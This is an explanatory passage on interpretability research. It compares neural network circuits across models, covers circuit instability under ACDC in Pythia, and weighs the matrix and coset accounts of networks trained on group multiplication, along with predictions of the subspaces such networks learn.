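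Some of the similarity follows from the task, because any model that solves it for random tokens has to connect [B] with the [A] before it and then find that connection again. The curve circuit in a ViT raised the same problem, since a network that detects curves will probably detect lines first. In both fields, the evidence for shared features across architectures is stronger than the evidence for shared wiring, perhaps partly because researchers have compared so few circuits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not quantitatively measure how similar the two circuits are.

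### Circuits that change with the input

Before comparing the circuits of two models, it helps to know how stable a circuit is within one model. In the preprint *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this in Pythia with a copying task much like induction. After a text such as A B C D ... A B C, the model has to predict D. They kept the task the same but varied how common the tokens were in Pythia's training data.

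The study extracted three circuits for each of four token frequency ranges and a mixed control in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75 circuits. It used ACDC, which removes connections one by one if they have little effect on the output. The circuits for common and rare tokens contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. A researcher could easily conclude that the models process common and rare tokens differently.

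Functional tests did not support that conclusion. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most frequency ranges achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal activations from common and rare tokens also appeared interchangeable when swapped. Even repeated extractions with the same frequency range produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the method returns one of many sets of connections that do the same job.

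A negative result like this could mean that the tests are too weak, so the researchers checked them on small transformers that did use different mechanisms. These models had to copy from the text or answer from memory depending on a cue, and the tests detected the difference. For the copying task in Pythia, the tests could reliably detect an advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for a circuit on its own frequency range, but they might miss smaller ones. The study also doesn't rule out differences in individual features or token positions.

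The result depends on how strictly one tests a circuit. Suppose an attention head has 100 outgoing connections and the circuit includes three of them. A lenient test keeps all 100 active, while a strict one keeps only the three. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher under the lenient test, which hid the differences between circuits and made the incomplete ones look adequate.

Żukowska and colleagues had already found that circuits for one class in a ViT varied with the sample of images, and suggested redundancy as the reason. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran functional tests for a similar effect in language models. If two circuits extracted from one model can differ but function the same, low overlap between circuits from two models is weak evidence that the models work differently. Researchers can test whether one model's circuit works in another model with the same architecture.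 To do this between a transformer and Mamba, or a CNN and a ViT, they would first have to decide which parts correspond.

### Networks that learn to combine movements

Small networks trained on exactly defined tasks can avoid some of these difficulties. Chughtai and colleagues trained such networks on finite groups, and the results led them to favour weak over strong universality. For example, six movements return a triangle with numbered corners to the same outline: doing nothing, rotating it by 120 or 240 degrees, and flipping it across one of three axes. Given two movements, the network has to name the single movement with the same result. Two rotations by 120 degrees, for instance, equal one by 240 degrees. The network trains on some of the 36 combinations and has to work out the rest.

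In the matrix method that Chughtai and colleagues describe, the network scores every possible answer $c$ to the inputs $a$ and $b$ with

$$s(c) = \mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for movement $a$ and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The correct answer cancels the product exactly, which leaves the identity matrix and the highest possible score.

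Their evidence came mainly from permutations of five objects, a group with 120 elements. Two sets of such matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in one network's output scores. Removing the part of the hidden layer that represented the larger set's matrix for the combined permutation destroyed the network's performance. Across 50 seeds, networks learned the same two sets most often. Transformers consistently learned fewer sets than simpler networks.

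### A rival account of the same networks

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment for permutations of five and six objects and came to a different conclusion. In their account, the networks use sets of permutations called cosets rather than matrix multiplication. Each neuron sorts the permutations into these sets, such as all those that move object 1 to position 3, and checks whether the answer belongs to one of them.

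In the triangle example, suppose the first movement takes corner 1 to position $k$, and the second takes whatever is at position $m$ to position 3. The two together take corner 1 to position 3 only if $k = m$. A pair of neurons can check this by computing

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(k-m) + \mathrm{ReLU}(m-k)$$

which is zero only when $k$ and $m$ are equal. The pair therefore fires when corner 1 definitely does not end up at position 3. Checks like this for every corner and position are enough to identify the answer.

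Stander and colleagues noticed that almost every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to cosets. They then tested the proposed circuit with causal experiments.

Both accounts can fit the same outputs. Suppose an ideal version of the coset network scores each answer by the number of corners that it puts in the right place. For two rotations by 120 degrees, the scores are

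| Possible answer | Matrix score | Corners in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 240 degrees | 2 | 3 |
| Do nothing | −1 | 0 |
| Rotate by 120 degrees | −1 | 0 |
| Any of the three flips | 0 | 1 |

The last column is always one more than the matrix score. The same is true for permutations of any number of objects with the "standard" set of matrices, one of the two sets that explained most of the outputs in the network Chughtai and colleagues examined. So even a perfect match between the network's outputs and the matrix scores wouldn't show which of the two algorithms the network uses. Removing the part of the hidden layer that represents the combined matrix wouldn't show this either, because it would also remove the information about where each object ends up.

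Two groups of researchers examined the same small architecture on a completely known task and still disagreed about its algorithm. They may mostly have been describing it at different levels. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, credit a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues with reconciling the two accounts. Comparisons of larger models have the same problem, since two networks could appear to use different algorithms because different people described them.

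### Predicting the features before training

In a preprint, Jeong and colleagues take a more abstract approach and calculate, before training a network, what it should learn. These networks often memorise their training examples quickly but get new combinations right only much later, a delay known as grokking. Jeong and colleagues propose that during this delay the network searches for a particular subspace, a small set of directions in which to represent the group's elements.

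The group's multiplication table determines which subspaces are possible. If the subspace must stay the same when the elements are renamed in a way that preserves the task, it must be a combination of a few basic blocks, one for each set of matrices. The chosen blocks must also distinguish all the elements. For permutations of five objects, the two smallest subspaces that meet these conditions each have 16 of the 120 possible dimensions.

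When Jeong and colleagues confined a network's representation of its inputs to one of these subspaces from the start, the median time until it handled new combinations fell from 64,050 training steps to 150. They also tried blocks that can't distinguish all the elements. In the triangle example, one block only separates flips from the other three movements. A network with only that block can narrow the answer to three possibilities, so its accuracy can't exceed one third. Jeong and colleagues calculated such limits beforehand and report that accuracy stopped at them. In networks without any intervention, the representations moved towards the predicted subspace long before accuracy on new combinations rose.

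These experiments make weak universality testable because the possible solutions are known before anyone examines a network. They also suggest more agreement between networks than Chughtai and colleagues found. Jeong and colleagues report that networks trained on different parts of the table ended in the same subspace, whereas some networks in the earlier study learned larger sets of matrices than they needed. Differences in training may explain the discrepancy.

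The method requires exact knowledge of the task's symmetries, which photographs and ordinary text don't provide. Rotation is only an approximate symmetry for image recognition, since the sky is usually at the top of a photograph and a 6 upside down is a 9. A similar calculation might predict how the curve detectors in a family relate to one another, but not that a network should detect curves at all.
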